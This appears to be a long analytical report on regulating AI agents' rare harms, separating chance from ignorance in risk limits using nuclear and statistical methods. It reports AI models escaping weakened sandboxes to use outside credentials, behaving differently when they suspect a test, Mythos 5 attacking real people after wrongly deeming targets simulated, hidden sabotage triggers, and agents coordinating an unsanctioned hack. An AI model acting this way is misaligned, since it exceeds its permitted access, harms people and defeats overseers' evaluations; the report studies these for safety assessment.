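Suppose a water tank has a median capacity of 1 g, meaning shaking with a peak acceleration equal to gravity, with a spread of 0.25 for chance and 0.35 for ignorance. Its HCLPF (high confidence of low probability of failure) capacity is 0.37 g. If tests of the tank's anchor bolts halve the spread for ignorance, the HCLPF capacity rises to 0.50 g, although the tank is no stronger. For new reactor designs, the NRC expects the whole plant to have an HCLPF capacity at least 1.67 times the shaking it was designed for. If that shaking is 0.25 g, the plant needs 0.42 g, and the tests could determine whether it meets the requirement.

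If the engineers average over their ignorance, the tank has about a 1% probability of failing at 0.37 g. When the spreads from chance and ignorance are similar in size, "95% confidence of at most 5%" and "a mean of about 1%" correspond to nearly the same level of shaking. The two rules diverge when the ignorance is much larger than the chance, or when the distribution is lumpy, as in case B.

Guidance for advanced reactors uses both. In 2020 the NRC endorsed a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. Designers estimate the frequency of each type of accident and the radiation dose at the site boundary, then compare them with a target line that sets lower frequencies for higher doses. At a dose of 750 rem over 30 days, for example, the target is 5 in 10 million per plant-year. The NRC cautions that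 the line is a tool for judging margins, not a regulatory limit.

The designers classify each type of accident by its mean frequency but also check the percentiles. Accidents that happen more than once in 10,000 plant-years belong to a category with stricter requirements than rarer ones. If an accident has a mean frequency of once in 20,000 plant-years and a 95th percentile of once in 5,000, its range crosses the boundary, and the designers have to evaluate it in both categories. For the accidents that determine how strong the safety equipment must be, the 95th percentile of the dose must not exceed the legal limit of 25 rem.

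Since a designer could pass such checks by dividing one large risk into many small ones, the method also limits the total risk. For the average person living within a mile of the site, the annual risk of early death from all accidents combined may be no more than 5 in 10 million. These limits don't help with accidents that the designers did not think of. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) therefore advises designers to search for possible accidents "without preconceptions or reliance on predefined lists".

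An analysis can separate chance from ignorance even when there is no rule for using the result. In 1997 NASA launched the Cassini probe to Saturn, carrying about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide to generate electricity. The safety analysts treated differences in how an accident might unfold, such as those caused by the weather on the day, separately from doubts about their own models, and reported the risk at several levels of confidence. No regulation specified the confidence level at which the risk had to be below a limit. The White House had to approve the launch, so officials there made that judgement for a single mission. A regulator who has to treat many developers alike needs to choose the confidence level in advance.

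### Separate settings for bad luck and ignorance

A failure rate gives every serious harm the same weight, but an agent's failures may range from a lost file to a regional blackout. When harms vary in size, limiting how often they happen is not enough. In the method that Löhr and colleagues published in October 2026, the setting τ (tau) controls how much weight a program gives its worst outcomes, and α (alpha) controls how many models it takes into account.

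The first setting uses a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst share τ of outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 90 cause no loss, nine cause a loss of 10 and one causes a loss of 500. The average loss is 5.9 and the 95th percentile is 10. With τ at 5%, the CVaR is the average of the five worst losses:

(500 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 108

If the largest loss were 50,000 instead of 500, the 95th percentile would still be 10, but the CVaR would rise to about 10,000. When τ is 1, the CVaR is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 0, it approaches the largest possible loss. If all harms are the same size and the failure rate is below τ, the CVaR is the failure rate multiplied by a constant, so τ matters only when some harms are worse than others.

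The second setting, α, is the cut-off for relative likelihood that determines the credal set. A statistical theorem connects α to confidence. With plenty of data and one unknown number, an α of about 0.15 gives a set that contains the true value about 95% of the time. A lower α gives more confidence.

The program combines the two by choosing the prediction p that minimises

the highest value, over all q in the credal set, of E_q[max(loss − v, 0)]

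Here E_q is the average if q is the true distribution, and v is the loss at which the worst share τ of losses begins. The program ignores losses below v, averages the excess above it, and optimizes for the credible distribution that makes this average highest. It finds v by trying many values on data not used for training.

This makes predictions less confident. Suppose a medical program estimates a probability of 80% for one diagnosis and 20% for another, and its penalty rises steeply as the probability it reports for the true diagnosis falls. It minimises its average penalty by reporting 80% and 20%. In an example with v set to 0.5, it does best to report about 61% and 39%, because this reduces the large penalty it receives when the less likely diagnosis is right.

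Several older decision rules are special cases of the method.

| α | τ | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Trusts the best-fitting model and minimises the average loss |
| 1 | Below 1 | Trusts the best-fitting model and minimises the average of the worst losses |
| Below 1 | 1 | Minimises the highest average loss that any credible model gives |
| Below 1 | Close to 0 | Prepares for the worst outcome that any credible model allows |
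| Close to 0 | Any | Prepares for the worst conceivable outcome |

The first row corresponds to a limit on chance alone, and the third to the worst-credible-model rule. The table omits the mean rule because the method doesn't assign weights to the models.

To make this practical for neural networks, Löhr and colleagues calculate a separate credal set for each new case, based on how many similar cases are in the network's training data. The size of the set depends on ln(1 ÷ α) divided by the amount of similar evidence, so ten times as much evidence reduces this ratio to a tenth.

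In one experiment, they trained a network to classify images of blood cells and then tested it on increasingly distorted images. As the network's accuracy fell, their credal sets grew considerably, while those of earlier methods barely changed. In another, they trained a network on one collection of photographs and tested whether it could detect when an image came from a different collection. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the method assigned higher uncertainty to the unfamiliar one 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The best earlier methods did so 91% to 97% of the time, so the improvement was small.

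The full method, with both settings, limited the worst losses on distorted images of human tissue at least as well as the other methods did, at every level of distortion and with τ at 1%, 5% and 20%. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when the images were clear and lower when they were badly distorted, so in this test caution helped most when the new images differed most from the training data.

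The simulated car shows why both settings are useful. The credal set kept the car off the short route before the records contained a crash. Once the car had enough records to estimate the danger well, the credal set was small, and the focus on the worst losses kept the car on the detour.

These are small experiments with image classifiers and a simple map, and the harms in them are common enough to measure. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their credal sets can come with formal guarantees. A regulator could still use the same structure and require the CVaR of an agent's harms to stay below a limit under every credible model. The regulator would then have to choose three values (τ, α and the limit) instead of one.

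### What the remaining 5% can hide

CVaR also offers a remedy for the main weakness of the confidence rule, which is that it ignores how bad the remaining 5% is. In case B, the agent passes despite a 1% chance of about 100 serious harms in 10,000 tasks. The rule guarantees very little about the mean, because the assessors could put 95% of their weight on a rate exactly at the limit and 5% on certain failure:

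0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501

An agent can therefore pass the confidence rule with a mean failure rate 500 times the limit. A smaller δ lowers this possible mean only in proportion. To guarantee a mean close to the limit without any other information, δ would have to be much smaller than 1 in 10,000, and assessors can rarely justify such confidence in a new AI system.

A regulator can add a second step, as the EPA did for large releases at WIPP. Suppose the assessors must also be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The agent in case B now fails, because the dangerous model has 1% weight and a failure rate of 1 in 100. The highest mean that could pass both steps is about 0.0011, which is 11 times the limit, compared with 500 times with the first step alone. The rule still doesn't limit how bad the cases beyond the last step can be. At WIPP, a 1 in 2,000 chance of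 a release 1,000 times the limit would comply.

Averaging over the worst 5% of the weight leaves no such gap. This is the CVaR again, but across the assessors' models instead of across outcomes. In case B, the worst 5% consists of the 1% on the dangerous model and another 4% on the benign one, so the average is

(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.00001) ÷ 0.05 = 0.002

That is 20 times the limit, so the agent fails. If the dangerous model predicted harm on half of the tasks, the figure would be 0.1. The average of the worst 5% is never lower than the 95th percentile or the overall mean, so an agent that passes this test also passes the confidence rule and the mean rule. However, the assessors must again estimate how bad the dangerous model is, which the confidence rule did not require.

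Defenders of the plain confidence rule can reply that such estimates are often guesses, and that a stricter test based on guesses may not be safer. This is a good reply when something else limits the damage. If a reliable safeguard keeps the agent's failure rate at or below 5 in 10,000 under any model, then an agent that passes the confidence rule has a mean failure rate of at most 1.2 in 10,000, only slightly above the limit. Without such a safeguard, the remaining 5% of probability may account for most of the expected harm.

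## Can chance and ignorance be told apart in an AI system?

Three of the four rules require assessors to divide their uncertainty about an agent into chance and ignorance. The fourth, the mean rule, treats the two alike. If the division is arbitrary, the results of the other three rules are partly arbitrary too.

### A label that depends on the model

Chance is the uncertainty that remains when someone knows the right model, but models of the same thing can differ in detail. In a casino's model, a die's six faces are equally likely and every roll is pure chance. A physicist with a high-speed camera could model the die's motion and predict some of the rolls. To the physicist, part of what the casino calls chance is ignorance of how the die left the hand.

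In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (chance) if the modeller doesn't. The label therefore depends on what the modeller can do as well as on the world, and it can change. An engineer designing a bridge may treat the strength of its concrete as chance, because the concrete hasn't been poured yet and can't be tested. Once the bridge is built, an inspector can drill out a sample and test it, so the same uncertainty becomes ignorance.

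Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels "chance" and "ignorance" as useful in practice because they show which uncertainties someone could reduce. This helps an engineer decide what to study next. The labels are a weaker basis for a safety limit, because two competent developers could label the same uncertainty differently and get different verdicts on the same agent.

Even a standard example of chance involves some ignorance. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider the wind load on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers use historical records to estimate how it varies, and longer records would improve the estimate.

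### Measures that are supposed to separate them

Machine-learning researchers have tried to do the sorting by calculation. The usual method starts with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Given several models that fit the data, the researcher calculates

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

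The left side, called predictive entropy, is meant to measure total uncertainty. The first term on the right is meant to measure chance. The mutual information is meant to measure ignorance, and it is zero when all the models agree.

This works for the trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. The average prediction is 1/2, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each of the two possible coins is perfectly predictable, so the whole bit counts as ignorance. An assessor who knows nothing about a coin might instead give equal weight to every bias from 0 to 1. The average prediction is again 1/2, but most of the possible coins are unpredictable. Their average entropy is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits for ignorance. The assessor who knows nothing about the coin scores lower on ignorance than the one who has narrowed it down to two possibilities.

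Mutual information correctly measures how much learning the coin's bias would help to predict the next toss, but a regulator needs to know how much the failure rate might change. In case A, the formula attributes over 70% of the entropy to chance, because serious harm is rare under both models and knowing which one is right would barely help to predict the outcome of the next task. Yet from knowing which model is right, the regulator would learn whether the agent is ten times below the limit or 100 times above it.

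Another common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, notes that researchers use mutual information for some kinds of network and the variance among networks for others, which makes the different kinds hard to compare. Disagreement also misses any error that all the networks share. If they all learned from the same data, and it contained no example of a dangerous instruction, they may all be confidently wrong about one.

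Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. In one of their examples, a standard network was 95% confident that a photograph of a pug showed a swing. A network designed to represent its ignorance also got the photograph wrong, but with only 33% confidence. They also report that some methods that estimate ignorance directly do not produce lower estimates as data accumulate. Ignorance is by definition what more knowledge could reduce, so these estimates must be measuring something else.

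Manchingal and colleagues recommend credal sets, among other tools, but the size of a credal set can mislead too. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, found that a set's volume works as a measure of ignorance when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are more. Suppose a task can end in no harm, minor harm or major harm. The assessors know that the probability of minor harm is exactly 1 in 1,000, but know nothing about major harm. All the possible probabilities for the three outcomes form a triangle, and the assessors' credal set is a line across it. A line has no area, so the measured ignorance is zero, although the probability of major harm could be anything from 0 to 0.999.

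Other researchers get useful results from estimating chance and ignorance separately. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) predicts a range for an unknown quantity, such as a price, by adding the two estimates after multiplying each by a factor tuned on data the model has not trained on. Across 17 datasets, these ranges were on average 28% narrower than ranges based on one of the estimates alone and 17.5% narrower than ranges based on the other, and they still contained the true value about as often as intended.

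This success doesn't show that the method separates chance from ignorance correctly because, as Azizi and colleagues point out, the tuning compensates for one poor estimate by giving more weight to the other. They also drew their test data at random from the same datasets as the training data, whereas an agent's real tasks may differ from its tests. For rare harms from a new agent, no general formula can yet separate chance from ignorance, so people have to do it by examining where each doubt comes from.

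### Sorting the doubts about an agent

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and picking one at random. The same agent can therefore handle a task safely in one run and cause harm in the next. Testers can measure this chance by repeating the task. If the developer switches off the random choice, a task ends almost the same way every time. Uncertainty about whether the agent will fail on a task no one has run yet is then ignorance rather than chance.

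An AI agent's failure rate can depend on its future mix of users, which involves both chance and ignorance. Suppose the agent causes serious harm on 1 in 1,000 emergency tasks and almost never on routine ones. If 1% of its tasks are emergencies, its failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. If new customers raise that share to 20%, the rate rises to about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. Which task arrives next is a matter of chance, but the future share of emergencies is unknown. Past records would help estimate that share, but they can't settle it because it also depends on decisions customers haven't made yet.

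A hidden trigger is different. The agent may have learned during training, by accident or through an attacker's interference, to sabotage its work whenever it sees a certain phrase. Whether it has learned this doesn't vary from task to task. The same is true of an unwanted goal that no test has revealed.

| Source of doubt | Does it vary from task to task? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes, at a rate that testers can measure | Chance |
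| Which requests arrive | Yes, but in unknown proportions | Chance for the variation, ignorance for the proportions |
| Hidden trigger | No | Ignorance |
| Untested goal | No | Ignorance |
| Different behaviour in tests and in use | No | Ignorance |

The middle column provides a workable test. If an uncertain question has the same answer on every task the agent will ever do, the uncertainty cannot average out over those tasks, however many there are.

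### How to pass by changing a label

Without such a test, a developer could meet a limit on paper. Suppose the assessors think there is a 94% chance that an agent's failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a 6% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 because the agent has a hidden trigger. They are only 94% confident that the agent is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, so it fails the 95% confidence rule.

The developer now argues that the trigger is a matter of chance. Training is partly random, and 6% of training runs leave a trigger behind. An agent from this process therefore has a known failure rate of

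0.94 × 0.00001 + 0.06 × 0.001 = 0.0000694

which is within the limit. The developer has turned a doubt about this agent into a fact about a population of agents, and with no ignorance left, the agent passes at any level of confidence. It also passes the worst-credible-model rule, because only one model remains. But if this particular agent has the trigger, it still fails ten times as often as the limit allows. The mean was 0.0000694 before the change as well, so the developer gains nothing under the mean rule.

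When the rule limits chance alone, a developer gains by doing the opposite and relabelling chance as ignorance. Suppose an agent causes serious harm in 1 in 100 tasks that involve old control software and 1 in 100,000 tasks that involve new software. If 5% of its tasks involve old software, the overall rate is about 5 in 10,000, and the agent fails. The developer could instead say that nobody knows which software the next customer uses, assume the likelier case of new software, and report 1 in 100,000.

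Analysts can also relabel uncertainty without meaning to deceive. Many simulate ignorance and chance in separate stages, as DOE did for the WIPP repository. If they move a quantity from the ignorance stage to the chance stage, the curves lie closer together and the risk looks better known. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to show how this sorting can lead people to misread the upper and lower bounds on a probability.

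A regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to one agent, with its safeguards, over its whole period of use. Anything that stays the same over that period would count as ignorance, while anything that varies would count as chance only to the extent that the developer has measured how often it takes each form. The trigger would be ignorance, since other training runs are irrelevant to what this agent contains. The old software would be chance, because the developer knows its share of the tasks.

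Some doubts would remain hard to classify as chance or ignorance. For those, assessors could calculate the result both ways and use the stricter one. PNNL, a US government laboratory, proposed a similar check of whether a reactor-safety study's conclusions would hold if the classification changed. It notes that this ambiguity is well known even in conventional risk assessment, and that some analysts consider it unimportant when it doesn't affect a decision.

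Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition has another gap because it depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce an uncertainty. A developer who never looks for hidden triggers might honestly see no way to find them. So the regulator should ask what a competent investigator with full access to the agent could learn, rather than what the developer chose to find out.

### When more tests do not help

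More testing reduces one kind of ignorance, which is sampling error. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction f of n independent test scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) ÷ n)

so 100 times as many scenarios give a margin one-tenth as wide. But this margin concerns the rate in tests of the same kind. It doesn't cover doubt about whether the agent behaves in the same way when people use it.

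Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show how large that doubt can be. Anthropic gave the model tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, and deliberately left the sandbox insecure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

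Suppose that the rate in real use could be anywhere from a third of the test rate to three times as high. The number of scenarios then makes surprisingly little difference:

| Scenarios (hypothetical) | Plausible rate in tests | Plausible rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0% to 4.2% | 0.7% to 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% to 3.4% | 0.9% to 10.3% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% to 3.2% | 1.0% to 9.6% |
| Unlimited | 3.1% | 1.0% to 9.3% |

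The rate in such tests could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary work. The test scenarios are unusually tempting. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that places something useful for the task just outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models. Ordinary work probably offers fewer such temptations, so the test rate may be too high.

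It may also be too low, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

If s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, then

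test rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

The 96% comes from a different test, but suppose it also held in the sandbox. If the model never misbehaved when suspicious, all of the 3.1% would come from the other 4% of scenarios, and it would have misbehaved in about 78% of those (0.031 ÷ 0.04). Nothing suggests that this extreme case is true, but the sandbox result alone cannot rule it out, however many times the test is repeated.

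The bound depends heavily on how testers define suspicion. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audits. With s at 43%, the highest possible rate without suspicion falls to 5.4%. cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, cites the 43% figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

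A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. But models can also use the suspicion that they are being tested as an excuse for harmful behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often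 concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in these recreations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Running more tests that the model recognises as tests cannot settle the disagreement.

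Different experiments might reduce this doubt. In earlier work, UK AISI ran real users' tasks through its test setup, and the models could not reliably tell them from the original records of real use. The models could still partly recognise the scenarios AISI had written to test safety, which matter most here. Researchers can also alter a model's internal workings to suppress its awareness of being tested, then measure what changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to those workings for this reason. Evaluators with this access can see a way to reduce the doubt that those who can only read a model's answers may miss.

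### Declaring the model in advance

The best reply to these difficulties is that a regulator only needs to separate chance from ignorance relative to a declared model, provided everyone uses the same model and nobody changes it after seeing the results. The separation doesn't have to hold for every possible observer. Similarly, a casino can regulate its dice without settling whether physics makes the rolls predictable.

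Earthquake specialists already work in roughly this way. *Treatment of Uncertainty* explains that guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, an American expert group, requires analysts to treat chance and ignorance separately, document where each comes from and show users the full extent of the ignorance.

For an AI agent, the declaration would have to specify which version and safeguards the limit covers, how long the agent will be in use and which features of its tasks vary. It would also need a figure for how much the agent's behaviour in use might differ from its behaviour in tests. Otherwise "95% confidence" would cover only sampling error, and the agent could pass because the statistical model leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

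Using that figure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the developer has evidence, at 97.5% confidence, that the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in tests. To show that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 in use, the developer must then show, also at 97.5% confidence, that its failure rate in tests is below 1 in 100,000. The two chances of error add up to no more than 5%. The test would take about 369,000 tasks completed without harm, instead of the 30,000 that are enough when the failure rate is the same in tests and in use.

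The factor of ten has to come from outside the test, such as from a trial on real tasks, monitoring after release, or experiments that suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts that an audit's relevance to real use depends on whether a similar situation could arise there and whether the model would behave the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses known misalignment separately from unknown misalignment, and lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. Declaring a factor and defending it would be a small further step.

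If a developer can't justify any factor, the declared model doesn't support a claim of 95% confidence, and the regulator should not accept one. The regulator should also reopen the declaration when experience contradicts it, for example if the agent misbehaves in use more often than the factor allows. Even a well-supported declaration leaves out completeness uncertainty, because unlisted risks can't be labeled.

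## How the two kinds add up over time and across copies

Two systems can have the same probability of causing harm in their first month but very different probabilities of causing it within five years. The difference depends on how much of the risk is shared across months, tasks and copies rather than arising independently in each.

### Five per cent a month

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. If it faces the same risk every month, whatever happened before, the chance that it gets through 60 months without a catastrophe is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 95%.

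The 5% could instead be doubt about whether the system is safe at all. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that it will never cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that it will cause one on its first day. Running it for five years is then no riskier than running it for a day, and if the first day passes without a catastrophe, we know the system is safe.

Whether a risk compounds depends on whether the failures are independent, not on whether the risk comes from chance or ignorance. If a random step at start-up gives a system a harmful goal 5% of the time, and the system keeps whatever goal it gets, the risk comes from chance but stays at 5% however long it runs. Risk from ignorance can compound. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests contains wording that makes an agent fail every time, and nobody knows which wording. Nothing about the agent is random, but if requests arrive independently, the chance of at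 least one failure in 10,000 requests is 63%.

Most real systems probably mix the two patterns. If each model of the agent has a weight w and a failure rate f, the chance of at least one harm in n tasks is

w₁ × (1 − (1 − f₁)ⁿ) + w₂ × (1 − (1 − f₂)ⁿ) + …

In case A the mean failure rate is 0.001009. Someone who compounds that mean as if it were a known rate will greatly overestimate the chance that any harm occurs.

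| Tasks | Chance of at least one serious harm if the rate is known to be 0.001009 | The same chance in case A | Expected serious harms (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 19% | 10.1 |

In case A, the chance of harm climbs quickly to about 10%, because a dangerous agent soon causes harm, and then rises slowly as a benign agent's risk per task compounds. The expected number of harms is the same in both columns. A dangerous agent would cause about 100 harms in 10,000 tasks, so harm in case A is less likely but much worse if it happens.

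Software engineers can make use of risk that does not compound over time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification that starts from confidence that a program has no faults and derives a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. A program without faults never fails, so 95% confidence that a program has none gives at least a 95% chance that it will never fail, however long it runs. The theory is one way to make sense of aviation's development levels, which nobody can convert into a failure rate.

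The argument is hard to transfer to AI agents. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that no one can expect the machine-learning software in self-driving cars to be free of faults. Even the benign agent, which fails on average once in 100,000 tasks, has a 63% chance of causing serious harm within that many tasks.

### A thousand copies

The same arithmetic applies to copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing one serious harm in that time. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one harm is

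1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. Now suppose the 0.1% is the probability that all the copies share an unknown flaw, which will make every one of them cause harm. There is then a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 harms. The expected number is one in both cases, but other figures that a regulator might limit are very different.

| Figure to limit, per year | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
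|---|---|---|
| Best model's failure rate, per copy | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mean failure rate, per copy | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile of the failure rate, per copy | 0.1% | 0% |
| Worst credible failure rate, per copy | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one harm, all copies | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 or more harms, all copies | practically zero | 0.1% |

A limit on chance alone and a 95% confidence rule both fail to account for the shared flaw, because a 0.1% doubt is too small to affect either. The worst-credible-model rule accounts for it if a model with 0.1% weight counts as credible. The mean rule treats the two fleets alike, which is right if 1,000 harms are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one. A regulator who gives large accidents extra weight, as the American nuclear committee did, would count the shared flaw as worse.

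A limit on the whole fleet can also pass one pattern and fail the other. If the regulator allows at most a 10% chance of any harm, the independent copies fail and the flawed design passes. If it allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 or more harms, the independent copies pass and the flawed design fails. A regulator worried about both frequent accidents and mass failures needs both limits.

### Why copies fail together

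Nuclear engineers have estimated how much more often two neighbouring reactors would be damaged together than if they were independent. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports results for a site with two nearly identical reactors. Each has a core damage frequency of 1.25 in 10,000 per year of operation. If they were independent, the probability of damage to both in the same year would be about 1.6 in 100 million. The calculated frequency of damage to both at once is 1.3 in 100,000, about 800 times higher.

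Earthquakes account for 53% of that figure and loss of the plant's service water for another 25%. The analysts had little data on how strongly the reactors' failures are linked, so they chose pessimistic values, and 800 may be too high. But even if it were ten times too high, assuming that the reactors fail independently would still be badly wrong.

Copies of an AI model have more in common than two reactors do, since a request that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

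Some evidence supports the second warning. A classic experiment by Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the same program. They found that many failures were common to several versions. Buying models from different companies may not help much either. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found more correlation between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. A simulated market is a narrow test, but the finding suggests that independence may become harder to achieve as models improve.

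Shared errors weaken safeguards as well. If two AI reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss a given dangerous action 1 time in 10,000. If they miss the same actions, this happens 1 time in 100. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore focuses on the probability that a group of models all fail together, instead of each model's error rate. The nuclear analysts' correction for two pumps with the same unknown failure rate has a similar purpose.

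The expected number of harms is the same whether or not copies fail together, unless one copy's failure can cause another's. NRC's *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks* compares shared causes with spreading accidents at a site with n identical reactors, assuming that harm is proportional to the number of reactors damaged. For a shared cause such as an earthquake, the site's risk is n times the risk of one reactor. For an accident that starts in one reactor and spreads, it is up to n² times, because the accident can start in any of the n reactors and damage all of them. If each of the 1,000 copies had a 0.1% chance per year of starting a failure that spread to all the others, the expected number of harms could be as high as 1,000 a year instead of one.

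A failure rate measured on one isolated copy would not include harm that AI agents cause by acting together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 supposedly isolated agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

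### What a harmless record shows

When the risk comes from ignorance, experience can reduce it. In case A, 300 harmless tasks cut the weight on the dangerous model from 10% to about 0.5% and the mean to about 0.00006, which is within the limit. If everyone had known from the start that the agent fails on 1 task in 1,000, the same 300 tasks would not have changed the estimate.

Case A is an easy case for testing, because a model that fails on 1 in 100 tasks usually fails soon. If the dangerous model's failure rate were 1 in 300, it would still have about 4% weight after 300 harmless tasks. The mean would be 0.00014, above the limit, even though this model is less dangerous than the original. After n harmless tasks, the models to worry about most are often those with a failure rate of about 1 in n, because the record counts heavily against much worse models and much better ones add little to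 the mean.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to avoid guessing the dangerous rate. Assessors state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test. Zhao and colleagues prove that a prior with just two possible rates, as in case A, gives the least confidence.

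If the test produces no failures, the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where a test is least likely to expose it. The confidence that the agent is within the limit is then

0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 harmless tasks, compared with 75 in case A and 29,956 for the test that uses no prior. Sound evidence from before the test can therefore cut the testing needed by nearly three-quarters, without assuming how bad a bad agent would be. But the assessors have to justify the 90%, which may be difficult for a new kind of agent.

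All these figures hold only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car with a failure-free record from autumn and winter. How far that record supports a claim about spring and summer depends on the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous. For an AI agent, real use may well be more dangerous than the tests, since real users can make stranger requests and the agent may behave better when it recognises a test.

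The difference in scale between testing and deployment is a problem even when the tasks are alike. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its probability of producing harmful behaviour, even if the model's answer happened to be harmless. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries how the highest risk should grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

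That is good enough to warn a developer about failures that a count of passes and fails would miss. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and it can't predict a kind of failure if the test queries show no sign of it.

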